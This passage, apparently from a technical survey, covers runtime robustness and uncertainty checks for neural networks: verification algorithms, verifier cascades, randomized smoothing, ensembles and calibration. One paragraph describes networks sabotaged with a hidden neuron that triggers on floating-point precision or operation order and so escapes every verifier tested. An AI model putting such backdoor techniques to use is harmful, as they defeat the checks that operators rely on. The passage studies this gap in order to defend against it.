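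When the algorithm answers "robust", it is always right. If there were a counterexample, every point on the line segment from x to it would be within ε of x. The algorithm would queue each region that the segment passes through, and in the region where the label changes it would find a decision boundary closer than ε. It may examine unnecessary regions, because it measures distances to surfaces that extend beyond the region, but it can't skip a necessary one. The method is incomplete because it can also answer "unknown", which a runtime check has to treat as a failure.

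Fromherz and colleagues tested each network on 100 images with a limit of 120 seconds per image, using a desktop processor and a graphics card. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing. The Euclidean ε was 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 otherwise. In these tests the algorithm kept searching after an inconclusive boundary in case it later found a real counterexample, which roughly halved the number of unknowns.

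| Network (hidden layers × neurons) | Median time | Robust | Not robust | Unknown | Timed out | Robust and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 20 | 0.012 s | 87 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 82 |
| MNIST, 6 × 20 | 0.174 s | 79 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 74 |
| MNIST, 9 × 20 | 7.4 s | 44 | 16 | 3 | 37 | 42 |
| MNIST, 3 × 40 | 6.7 s | 54 | 6 | 3 | 37 | 51 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 × 200, trained for verification | 0.025 s | 81 | 14 | 4 | 1 | 73 |
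| Fashion-MNIST, 6 × 200, trained for verification | 0.087 s | 66 | 12 | 3 | 19 | 60 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 × 100, trained for verification | 0.057 s | 86 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 61 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, trained for verification | 0.058 s | 86 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 27 |

The median time is a poor guide to the slowest inputs. On the smallest network it was 0.012 seconds, but one of the 100 images was still unfinished after 120 seconds, ten thousand times as long. With nine layers instead of three, the median rose to 7.4 seconds and 37 images timed out. Many of these were probably robust. The nine-layer network classified 82 of the 100 images correctly and no method or attack found a counterexample for them, but the algorithm could certify only 42 of the 82.

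The method is still far faster than the exact tools that Fromherz and colleagues compared it with. On the smallest network, the solver GeoCert took a median of 11 seconds, and a solver based on mixed-integer programming took 97 seconds. On the nine-layer network, both had median times above the 120-second limit.

Training can make larger networks feasible to verify. The networks in the lower half of the table were trained to keep both the surfaces where neurons switch and the decision boundaries far from the training images, so fewer regions lie within ε. Verification never timed out on the 20-layer network, which has 2,000 hidden neurons. But such training can greatly reduce accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 network, the algorithm reached a verdict on every image and certified 86, but only 27 of those had the correct label, so a runtime check would have passed 59 wrong outputs.

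A variant of the algorithm may suit runtime use better. It examines the nearest surfaces first and keeps track of the largest radius it has proved so far, so a controller can stop it early and still have a valid radius. The variant was run for 60 seconds on three Fashion-MNIST networks with 2,000 to 3,000 hidden neurons. Fast-Lin, the linear relaxation method, took under two seconds but gave smaller radii on average. On a typical image, Fast-Lin's radius was 69 percent as large as the variant's on one network, 33 percent on another and 3.5 percent on the third.

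### How many problems solvers can settle

VNN-COMP, an annual competition held since 2020, compares verification tools on common problems. The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines, with settings that its developers supply (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 25 sets of problems. Those teams had to fix their settings before the organisers published the final test problems.

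Competition results tend to overstate how well a tool will perform for an ordinary user, since its developers can tune it to the kinds of network in the competition. König instead ran eight exact verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers from the research literature, with 100 images per classifier and ε = 0.012 in the maximum norm. One of the larger designs had six hidden layers of 500 neurons. An image counted as solved if a verifier determined whether the classifier was robust on it.

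For ReLU networks without pooling layers, at least one of the three verifiers that use a graphics card solved 92 percent of the MNIST problems and 95 percent of the CIFAR-10 problems. The five that use only an ordinary processor together solved 77 and 39 percent. No single verifier would do as well as these combined figures suggest. All three graphics-card verifiers solved the same 38 percent of the MNIST problems, but only one or two of them solved each problem in the other 54 percent. Networks with other kinds of layer were harder to verify. On MNIST networks with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, the graphics-card verifiers solved 32 percent of the problems, and the one processor-based verifier that could handle such networks solved about 1 percent.

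The study took about 16 years of processor time and one year of graphics-card time. These tools are useful for examining a network before deployment, when an unsolved problem can be left for later, but during operation an unsolved input counts as a failed check.

### A cascade of three checkers

Mangal and Păsăreanu argue that a system should run an exact check during operation anyway, because needless failures are costly. If a car has to stop or call a human whenever a check fails, its designers will want to avoid failures caused only by a loose bound. To limit the time this takes, they run three checkers in order:

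1. A fast bound tries to prove robustness. If it succeeds, the input passes.
2. If not, an attack searches for a counterexample. It starts from the input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that most increases the network's error, staying inside the ball. If it finds a different label, the input fails.
3. If the attack finds nothing, an exact solver decides.

Their experiments used the Lipschitz check from GloRo nets as the fast bound, projected gradient descent (a standard method) as the attack, and Marabou as the solver. They trained their networks for the Lipschitz bound.

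They tried the cascade on two small networks. One classifies MNIST digits and has 112 hidden neurons. The other has 196 and estimates how alert a driver is from measurements such as speed, lane position, eye movement and heart rate. It comes from SafeSCAD, a project on cars that sometimes ask the driver to take over, which recorded these measurements in a driving simulator. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each checker settled.

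| Data set and Euclidean ε | Inputs | Bound proved robustness | Attack found a counterexample | Solver decided | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10,000 | 92.11% | 7.12% | 0.76% | 0.01% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 10,000 | 45.02% | 49.52% | 5.28% | 0.18% |
| SafeSCAD, 0.05 | 11,819 | 54.36% | 35.77% | 8.49% | 1.38% |
| SafeSCAD, 0.15 | 11,819 | 42.19% | 45.68% | 10.9% | 1.23% |

Some inputs remained unresolved because Marabou accepts only linear constraints and can't represent a Euclidean ball. Mangal and Păsăreanu therefore ran it on two boxes, the largest that fits inside the ball and the smallest that contains it. A counterexample in the inner box is also in the ball, and a proof for the outer box also covers the ball. If Marabou finds neither, the input remains unresolved.

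Mangal and Păsăreanu conclude that a cascade is a reasonable choice in practice because the first two checkers settle most inputs and the solver rarely has to run. Their figures support the claim about how often the solver runs, though on SafeSCAD it ran on about one input in ten. They report no running times, so the figures don't show how long the cascade takes.

It is less clear that the solver was worth running at all. An exact check is meant to pass robust inputs that the bound has rejected, but Marabou found a counterexample for nearly every input that reached it. On MNIST it proved no inputs robust at either radius. On SafeSCAD it proved 0.02 percent of inputs robust at ε = 0.05, or about two of the 11,819, and none at ε = 0.15. The unresolved inputs might include a few more robust ones, but at most 1.4 percent of all inputs. In operation, the Lipschitz check alone would have made the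 same decision as the whole cascade on all but about two inputs across the four rows of the table.

The attack, too, can only confirm a failure. The cascade uses it to reduce the number of inputs that reach the solver, and it may have done this less well than it could have. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so in the inner box each pixel can change by only ε/28, or about 0.011 when ε is 0.3. For 77 inputs, the attack searched the whole ball and found no counterexample, but Marabou found one in the inner box for 76 of them. A more thorough attack might have caught many of these in much less time.

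### What the rare cases cost

Maleki and Adibi give a formula for the cost of a cascade. Every checker contributes its average time multiplied by the number of inputs that reach it. Per input, for three checkers, this is

mean time = t₁ + r₂t₂ + r₃t₃,

where t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the average times of the bound, the attack and the solver, and r₂ and r₃ are the shares of inputs that reach the attack and the solver.

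Suppose, for illustration, that the bound takes 1 millisecond, the attack 20 milliseconds and the solver 10 seconds. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the bound leaves 7.89 percent of inputs for the attack, which leaves 0.77 percent for the solver. The mean time is then

1 + 0.0789 × 20 + 0.0077 × 10,000 = 1 + 1.6 + 77 = about 80 milliseconds.

The solver runs on fewer than one input in a hundred but accounts for 77 of the average 80 milliseconds per input. More than 99 percent of inputs finish within 21 milliseconds, and the rest take over 10 seconds.

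The attack saves much more time than it takes here. Without it, all 7.89 percent would go to the solver, and the mean would be 790 milliseconds. On SafeSCAD at ε = 0.05, where 9.87 percent of inputs reach the solver, the same illustrative times give a mean of about one second even with the attack.

A cascade lowers the average time but makes the worst case slightly slower than using the solver alone, because the hardest inputs go through all three checkers.

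### When a slower check does pass more inputs

The results of Mangal and Păsăreanu probably depend heavily on their networks, which they had trained for the Lipschitz bound. Maleki and Adibi compared two networks with 500 hidden neurons each, trained on MNIST in different ways. Their cascade starts with a fast linear bound and, if that fails, uses semidefinite programming, a tighter but much slower relaxation. It includes no attack or exact solver.

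On a network trained for a different kind of bound, the linear bound alone certified 42 percent of the images at ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm, and the cascade, which adds the slow check, certified 88 percent. An attack found counterexamples for another 10 percent, so incompleteness errors account for at most the remaining 2 percent. On the network trained for the linear bound, the linear bound alone certified 82 percent at the same radius, and the cascade again certified 88 percent. At ε = 0.25, the linear bound alone certified 78 percent on this network, and the slow check added none.

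A slow second check mostly makes up for a mismatch between the training and the fast bound, and it is most useful to a team that has to use an existing network.

This cascade is too slow for a controller. At ε = 0.25, on the network not trained for the linear bound, semidefinite programming alone took an average of 156 minutes per image on a six-core processor, and the plain cascade took 134 minutes. A version that also leaves out constraints with little effect on the bound took 72 minutes and certified 36 percent of the images, compared with 22 percent for semidefinite programming alone. Maleki and Adibi explain that the semidefinite solver often failed to converge. Had it converged, semidefinite programming alone should have certified at least as many images as a cascade that tries looser methods first and ends with it.

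Adding stages can also make verification slower. In another version, the semidefinite check starts with a loose set of constraints and tightens it in steps. At ε = 0.25 this took 177 minutes, longer than running the full check straight away. The loosest set certified no images at that radius, so running it only added time.

### Sharing work between inputs

Verifying similar inputs together can also reduce the average verification time. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents BaVerLy, an exact verifier that does this. Images of the same digit can have very different pixel values. Even the closest pair in the MNIST test set differs by 0.33 in the maximum norm, much more than a typical ε, so a single set covering the ε-balls around both images would contain too many other images. Inside the network, however, images with the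 same label tend to become more similar from layer to layer.

BaVerLy therefore analyses each ball separately up to some intermediate layer, then continues with a small group of them as one problem. It groups balls for which mostly the same neurons are switched on. If the proof succeeds, every image in the group is robust. If it fails, BaVerLy removes the image that seems responsible, analyses it separately and continues with the rest. It also learns the best group size as it runs. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this was on average 2.3 times as fast as analysing one image at a time. In the best case it was 4.1 times as fast, and the total time fell from 24 hours to 6.

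Large batches suit testing before deployment better than operation, where images arrive one at a time and must be checked without waiting for similar ones. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen describe an earlier method, by Fischer and colleagues, that suits operation better. Developers verify thousands of balls around training images in advance and generalise the results into templates, which are sets of values at an intermediate layer proved safe. At runtime the check computes bounds layer by layer and stops as soon as they fall within a template. The preparation takes hours, and the method works only with incomplete checks, so some incompleteness errors remain.

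### Proofs about a network that no computer runs

Soundness has so far meant soundness for exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of operations can change a sum. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, whereas (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. A network adds thousands of products in each layer, and the order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many images the network processes at once. On some hardware, the order varies from run to run.

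A verifier may allow for rounding in its own calculations and still prove something only about the real-number network, not the network as it runs on a computer. *No Soundness in the Real World* demonstrates this gap with networks built to exploit it. The paper adds a neuron to an MNIST classifier with 98.11 percent accuracy. The neuron's output depends on the precision or the order of the sums, and in an environment that triggers it, the network's predictions change and accuracy falls to 0.11 percent. One such network, run on a graphics card with the PyTorch library, worked normally on batches of ten images but gave almost only wrong answers on single images. Testing it in batches would not reveal how it would fail in a vehicle, where images arrive singly.

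Every verifier in the experiment detected that network. But all ten verifier set-ups missed networks that misbehaved at a different precision from the verifier's own. All ten also missed a network that depended on an unusual order of addition, though it did not misbehave in any of the eight environments tested. The verifiers included β-CROWN, a close relative of αβ-CROWN, and other leading exact solvers.

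These networks were sabotaged. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually tiny compared with the margin, so a proof is most doubtful when the lower bound on the margin is barely above zero. Still, *No Soundness in the Real World* cites an experiment by Shanmugavelu and colleagues in which reordering operations alone produced adversarial inputs.

The same work discusses two remedies but implements neither. If the deployed network always performs its operations in the same known order, a verifier can compute intervals in that order with the same precision and rounding, and the resulting bound holds for that network. The bound is no longer guaranteed if the order varies randomly, and finding the worst possible order probably takes too much computation in general. The other remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number has the same number of digits after the point and rounding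 errors have a known limit. With either remedy, a certificate applies only to a particular implementation, so changing the processor, library or batch size could invalidate it even if the weights stay the same.

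## Checks that run the network many times

The bounds and solvers described so far analyse a network's weights, and they become slow or imprecise when the network is large. Other checks only need to run the network repeatedly on one input, changing something slightly each time, and measure how well the outputs agree. Randomized smoothing uses this agreement to certify robustness, while deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and test-time augmentation use it to compute a score without a proven guarantee.

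### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take a vote among noisy copies of the input. Each number in a copy gets its own random error from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The class that the network would choose most often, over all possible noise, is the prediction of the "smoothed classifier". Nobody can compute this prediction exactly, so the algorithm estimates it:

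1. It runs the network on a few noisy copies (100 in their experiments) and picks the most frequent class.
2. It runs the network on n fresh noisy copies (usually 100,000) and counts the votes for that class.
3. From the count it computes p, a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets this class. The bound is too high with probability at most α.
4. If p is 1/2 or less, it abstains. Otherwise it returns the class and the Euclidean radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

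Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable is below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.933) is about 1.5. A pointwise check based on this algorithm passes the input if the radius is at least ε.

Suppose at least 93.3 percent of noisy copies get the label "runway". Cohen and colleagues prove that the most fragile network with this vote has a flat boundary 1.5σ from the input, with "runway" on the near side and another class on the far side. Moving the input 1.5σ straight towards the boundary ties the vote, because half the noisy copies then fall on each side. For any shorter move, in any direction, "runway" keeps its majority, so the radius is 1.5σ. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote alone can't guarantee a larger radius.

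### What the certificate covers

The guarantee is probabilistic, and with α = 0.001 the chance of returning an invalid radius is at most 0.1 percent per input. A system that checks ten images per second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so this limit would allow 36 invalid certificates an hour on average. The real number should be far lower, because the error probability comes close to α only when the true radius is just below ε. The 0.1 percent limit holds for every input, because the randomness comes from the noise that the check draws and not from the choice of images.

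The guarantee also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. The controller therefore has to act on the result of the vote, because the certificate does not cover the network's output for the unaltered image.

For the vote to be accurate, the network must recognise very noisy images. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.25 moves it by about 97 in Euclidean distance, roughly a hundred times the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at that σ. Developers therefore train the network on noisy images. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) found that on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, smoothing certified the correct label for 63.4 percent of images when the network had trained on noise and 8.4 percent when it had not. More noise allows larger radii but lowers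 accuracy. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues were right on 67 percent of images at σ = 0.25, 57 percent at 0.5 and 44 percent at 1.

Smoothing works with any architecture, including networks far too large for a solver. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, it certified the correct label for 37 percent of images in 2019. The LipNeXt network of 2026, which needs only one forward pass, certified 22.4 percent at the same radius.

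A stable vote can still be wrong. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, ran smoothing on ImageNet with 2,000 noisy copies per image. At a radius of 0.14, it certified 70.1 percent of the images, but only 56.1 percent of all images were both certified and correct, so about one in five certified outputs was wrong.

### The price of a radius

The radius is largest when all n votes go to the same class. The lower bound p on that class's probability is then α^(1/n), because a class with a smaller probability would win all n votes with probability below α. With σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, 100 unanimous votes give p = 0.933 and a radius of 0.25 × 1.50, or about 0.375. With 100,000 unanimous votes, which take a thousand times as much computation, p is 0.99993 and the radius is 0.25 × 3.81, or about 0.95, which is about two and a half times as large.

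The last column below shows what happens if one noisy copy in a hundred gets another label.

| Noisy copies | Radius, unanimous vote | Radius, 99 percent of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.375 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 0.58 |

When 1 percent of the votes go to other classes, the radius cannot exceed 0.58, and 10,000 copies already give a radius close to that limit. Very large samples are worthwhile mainly for inputs with an almost unanimous vote.

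A runtime check only has to certify the chosen ε, and a small ε takes few votes. At the same σ and α, 21 unanimous votes certify the usual radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), and 301 certify 0.5. One dissenting vote among the 21 would fail the input, so a designer would usually take more. Fewer than ten votes can't certify any radius at this α, since even nine unanimous votes put p at only 0.46.

Running times in research papers look prohibitive because the papers usually report the full radius. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. They also describe a faster procedure that returns the smoothed classifier's label, or abstains, without computing a radius. With 100 noisy copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and abstained on 12 percent of images, which fell to 1 percent with 10,000 copies.

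### Cheaper certificates and what they give up

The simplest way to reduce the running time is to use fewer noisy copies and accept a smaller radius. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, applied smoothing to a model that answers questions about images. A second model sorted the answers into harmful and harmless, so the vote had two classes. On average, 100 noisy copies gave about 60 percent of the radius from 1,000 copies and half of the radius from 10,000. Certified accuracy was about 10 percent lower than with 1,000 copies and 15 percent lower than with 10,000. The radii in the unanimous column of the table have nearly the same ratios.

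A check with a fixed ε can also stop as soon as there are enough votes to decide the result. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voracek (2024) developed confidence bounds that stay valid when the algorithm checks the count after every vote. In timings by Lin and colleagues, his method reduced the average time from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. The guarantee for each input remains, but the running time varies. Inputs whose vote is close to the required share take longest, so a controller would need a cap on the number of copies.

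*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vote at runtime with a second network, trained to predict from the unaltered image how a vote among 10,000 noisy copies would turn out. The method then subtracts a safety offset, chosen on separate images, from the predicted vote share. One forward pass replaced 10,000, and certified accuracy fell by at most 0.84 percentage points on four data sets. However, the main comparison allowed every method a failure probability of 25 percent. For the second network, this probability is an average over inputs that resemble those used to choose the offset, so distribution shift can invalidate it. A lower failure probability requires a larger offset, which can shrink the certified radii. Preparing the training data and the network took the equivalent of 500 million to a billion forward passes. The method saves that many passes after 50,000 to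 100,000 images, or in less than three hours at ten images a second.

Zargarbashi and colleagues run the network on a single noisy copy of the input and pass the input if the score for its label exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold by running the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images, so that on average at most 5 percent of inputs pass even though a perturbation has changed their label. On ImageNet, the share of images that passed fell from 70.1 to 56.1 percent at a radius of 0.14, and from 54.7 to 29.0 percent at 0.5. The label still comes from a vote among 50 copies, so the method needs 51 forward passes instead of 2,000.

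They also tried a cascade that runs the quick test first and the full certificate only on inputs that fail it. The cascade took 829 forward passes on average and passed 72.4 percent of images. The full certificate alone passes 70.1 percent, so the other 2.3 percent are images it would have rejected.

Lin and colleagues replace the real votes with simulated ones. They use one forward pass and the network's derivatives to approximate how noise would spread the scores, then draw 100,000 votes from that approximation. This takes 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 instead of 9.8, but the resulting confidence bound applies to the approximation, which can differ greatly from the network's behaviour. For networks trained without noise, the method reported a certified correct label on 85.4 percent of CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5, whereas real votes supported one on only 8.4 percent. A count of 100,000 real votes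 measures the smoothed classifier almost exactly. If the two figures come from the same network, most of the fast certificates are false for its smoothed classifier, and a runtime check should not treat them as proofs.

### Disagreement as a warning

Smoothing tests whether noise would change the answer. It doesn't directly test whether the training data determined the answer, which is the concern when a camera captures something unfamiliar. Varying the network is one way to test this.

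A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture, trained separately from different random starting weights. Training pushes them all towards the same answers on familiar images, but they are freer to differ on unfamiliar ones. *Evidential Deep Learning for Uncertainty Quantification and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Jet Identification*, a physics study from 2025, uses ten networks in its ensemble baseline and calculates the standard deviation of each class's probability across them. The largest standard deviation is the disagreement score, and a check would fail any input whose score exceeds a threshold.

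Suppose five networks give "runway" probabilities of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.40. The average is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.21. If all five had given 0.81, the average would be the same but the standard deviation would be 0. Using the standard deviation as a score therefore adds information to the average confidence. The score also works for regression, where it is the spread of the networks' outputs.

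Monte Carlo dropout gets varied outputs from a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. After training, the network normally runs with all units on. Monte Carlo dropout instead keeps switching units off at random while the network is in use, and compares the outputs of several forward passes. The jet study used 10 passes, and *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) used 50.

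The score depends heavily on the share of units switched off. If the share is too small, the outputs hardly differ, and if it is too large, they become inaccurate. In the crash study, the network learned these shares during training. A team whose network has no dropout has to add it, and *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* (2025) found that adding it made predictions worse.

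Test-time augmentation keeps the network fixed and changes the input in ways that should either leave the answer the same or change it in a known way, such as a small shift, a different brightness or a mirror image. A mirrored taxiway image should give TaxiNet the same distance from the centre line with the opposite sign, so the program reverses the sign before comparing. Randomized smoothing also changes the input, but its proof depends on the known distribution of the noise, whereas agreement over a few hand-picked changes only shows that the output is stable under those changes.

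| Check | What varies | Typical forward passes | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | noise in the input | tens to 100,000 | one network |
| Deep ensemble | trained weights | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 networks |
| Monte Carlo dropout | units switched off | 10 to 50 | one network |
| Test-time augmentation | chosen changes to the input | one per version | one network |

All four also need working memory for the intermediate values of every copy that runs at the same time. An ensemble multiplies training time as well.

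### Errors that all the copies share

Agreement would be strong evidence of a correct answer if the networks made their mistakes independently. If each of five networks were wrong on 10 percent of inputs, all five would be wrong on only one input in 100,000. But if they always failed on the same inputs, all five would be wrong on 10 percent of inputs, and the disagreement score could be zero for every one of those mistakes.

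Real ensembles lie in between. Their members learn from the same images and labels, so a labelling mistake or a gap in the data affects all of them. If every truck in the training images stands upright, five networks may all mistake the white roof of an overturned truck for sky. Developers can measure how often members fail together, but only on inputs like those in their test set.

Monte Carlo dropout is probably more prone to this problem, because its variants share most of their weights and come from one training run. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) cites an argument by Fort and colleagues that ensembles usually do better because their members are less correlated. *VOLTA* (2026) reports that deep ensembles also did much better than Monte Carlo dropout on inputs unlike the training data in the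 original deep ensemble experiments. Test-time augmentation uses the same weights on every run, so it can't reveal an error that persists under all the chosen changes to the input.

### Single-pass substitutes

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate an ensemble. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) reports that training the student on the ensemble's average prediction works poorly because the uncertainty is hard to transfer. Part of the difficulty is that the average doesn't show whether the networks agreed. In the "runway" example above, the student would learn only 0.81, not the five probabilities behind it. One remedy is to train a small ensemble of students, which gives up some of the time saved. Another is to train a single network to estimate the ensemble's uncertainty directly, as in *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025).

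Last-layer Bayesian methods keep the trained network and treat only the weights of its final layer as uncertain. The most common one, the last-layer Laplace approximation, estimates the variances and covariances of these weights from how quickly the training error rises as they move away from their trained values. Where the error rises slowly, the data have not determined the weights precisely. If φ is the vector of values entering the final layer and Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights for one class, the variance of that class's score is φᵀΣφ. With 512 such values, this takes about 260,000 multiplications per class, far fewer than the forward pass of an image network.

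*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, lists two advantages of the method, which are that it needs no retraining and that its result can be calculated with a formula. The method's main weakness is that it ignores uncertainty in the earlier layers. If those layers map an overturned truck and an empty road to the same φ, both get the same variance, so the check can't tell them apart. The survey also warns that the method is over-confident unless the earlier layers satisfy constraints, which a designer would have to impose during training.

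Some designs repeat only part of the network. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) suggests a shared network with several final layers, trained to differ, as a lighter alternative to an ensemble. Early-exit ensembles attach extra outputs at several depths and compare them in one forward pass. In both designs the outputs share many layers, so an error in those layers reaches every output.

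### Batching and small computers

Counting forward passes overstates the delay on a large graphics card, which can process many noisy copies at once. Seferis and colleagues timed their model on four data-centre cards. The time stayed at about 1.6 seconds for up to about 50 copies, then rose to 2.8 seconds for 100 and 38 seconds for 1,000. Once the hardware is full, the remaining copies have to wait, and from 100 to 1,000 copies the time grew faster than the number of copies.

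Batching keeps the added time small only if the card would otherwise be partly idle. Seferis and colleagues note that the advantage may disappear when requests from different users share a batch. The same applies in a vehicle where one processor handles several cameras. An ensemble gains less from batching than the other methods because the hardware must load each member's weights separately.

Embedded computers have less spare capacity. Lin and colleagues measured the full 100,000-copy certificate for CIFAR-10 images, which are much smaller than those from a vehicle's camera. The last column shows the total divided by 100,000.

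| Hardware | Network | Time per image | Average per noisy copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 data-centre card | ResNet-110 | 9.8 s | 0.1 ms |
| Jetson Orin Nano, an embedded board with a graphics processor | ResNet-110 | 91.8 s | 0.9 ms |
| Jetson Orin Nano | SqueezeNet | 33.3 s | 0.3 ms |
| Raspberry Pi 4, a small general-purpose computer | SqueezeNet | 690.9 s | 6.9 ms |

At these rates, 100 copies would take about 0.09 seconds on the Jetson with the larger network, and 0.7 seconds on the Raspberry Pi even with SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small. On the smallest devices, a check can need too much memory even if it would be fast enough. *TCUQ* (2025), which concerns microcontrollers, compares its method with five-network ensembles and lists any ensemble that doesn't fit on the chip as "out of memory".

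## Calibrated confidence, thresholds and conformal prediction sets

The fastest check compares the network's softmax confidence with a threshold. But softmax confidence is not a reliable probability of being right, so a designer can't tell from the threshold alone how many errors will pass. Calibration adjusts the confidence to match observed accuracy. Conformal prediction leaves the scores unchanged and computes a threshold from the network's results on labelled examples.

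### Calibration error

A classifier is calibrated if its accuracy matches its confidence at every confidence level. For instance, 80 percent of the outputs with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

Few outputs have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort test outputs into bins and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs per bin:

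ECE = sum over all bins b of (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and n is the total. Two bins are enough to show the calculation:

| Bin | Outputs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Lower | 400 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. The network is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower one. With a single bin, the two errors would almost cancel and the ECE would be 0.01, since the average confidence over all 1,000 outputs is 0.81 and the accuracy is 0.82. The ECE therefore depends on how the outputs are binned, and figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

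### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that networks had become less well calibrated even as their accuracy improved. They recommend temperature scaling, which divides every class score by the same positive number T before the softmax. If two classes have scores of 4 and 1, softmax gives the first a confidence of 0.95. With T = 2, the scores become 2 and 0.5, and the confidence falls to 0.82. A T below 1 raises confidence.

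Developers choose T once, before deployment, using labelled images that the network did not train on. They pick the value that maximises the average log probability of the correct labels. At runtime the method adds one division per class, which takes negligible time compared with the forward pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the method can't lower accuracy, because dividing all the scores by T doesn't change which one is highest.

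### How well calibrated current networks are

The older finding that networks are overconfident no longer holds for all of them. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six image classifiers on ImageNet. The newer ConvNeXt was right on 86.2 percent of images and had an ECE of 0.094. It was underconfident, so its average confidence must have been around 77 percent. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8 percent, but had an ECE of only 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

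Distribution shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which worsens calibration in an overconfident network but can improve it in an underconfident one. On ImageNet-V2, a later set of photographs collected in the same way as the original, the ECE of the three newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the three older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

This also explains how temperature scaling can worsen calibration. If developers raise an underconfident network's confidence to fit clean images, its underconfidence no longer offsets the drop in accuracy on corrupted images. For EVA, another of the newer networks, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.034 on the most heavily corrupted images.

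*TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) reports the same effect in a Vision Transformer. The paper's own method, also called TrustMix, measures how far the network's internal values are from those in training and moves the output towards a default distribution as that distance grows. The table gives the ECE on clean images and on images with the strongest corruptions. All corrections used only clean images.

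| Network and images | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | TrustMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet, clean | 0.058 | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet, corrupted | 0.028 | 0.101 | 0.021 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100, clean | 0.063 | 0.041 | 0.033 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.288 | 0.225 | 0.192 |

TrustMix does best in every row, but on corrupted CIFAR-100 images (small photographs in 100 classes) its confidence is still off by 19 percentage points on average.

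A team can't assume that its own network will behave like these. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ImageNet networks on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the images, calibration error rose along with classification error in every design, including the newer ones. ConvNeXt still had the lowest calibration error. They attribute the newer designs' robustness on ImageNet to pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, which a team with a specialised camera is unlikely to have.

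### Why good calibration may catch no errors

A network that is right on 90 percent of inputs and always gives a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for a pointwise check. Calibration describes groups of outputs, and all of this network's outputs fall into one group. Any threshold below 0.9 accepts every output, including all the errors, and any threshold above 0.9 rejects everything.

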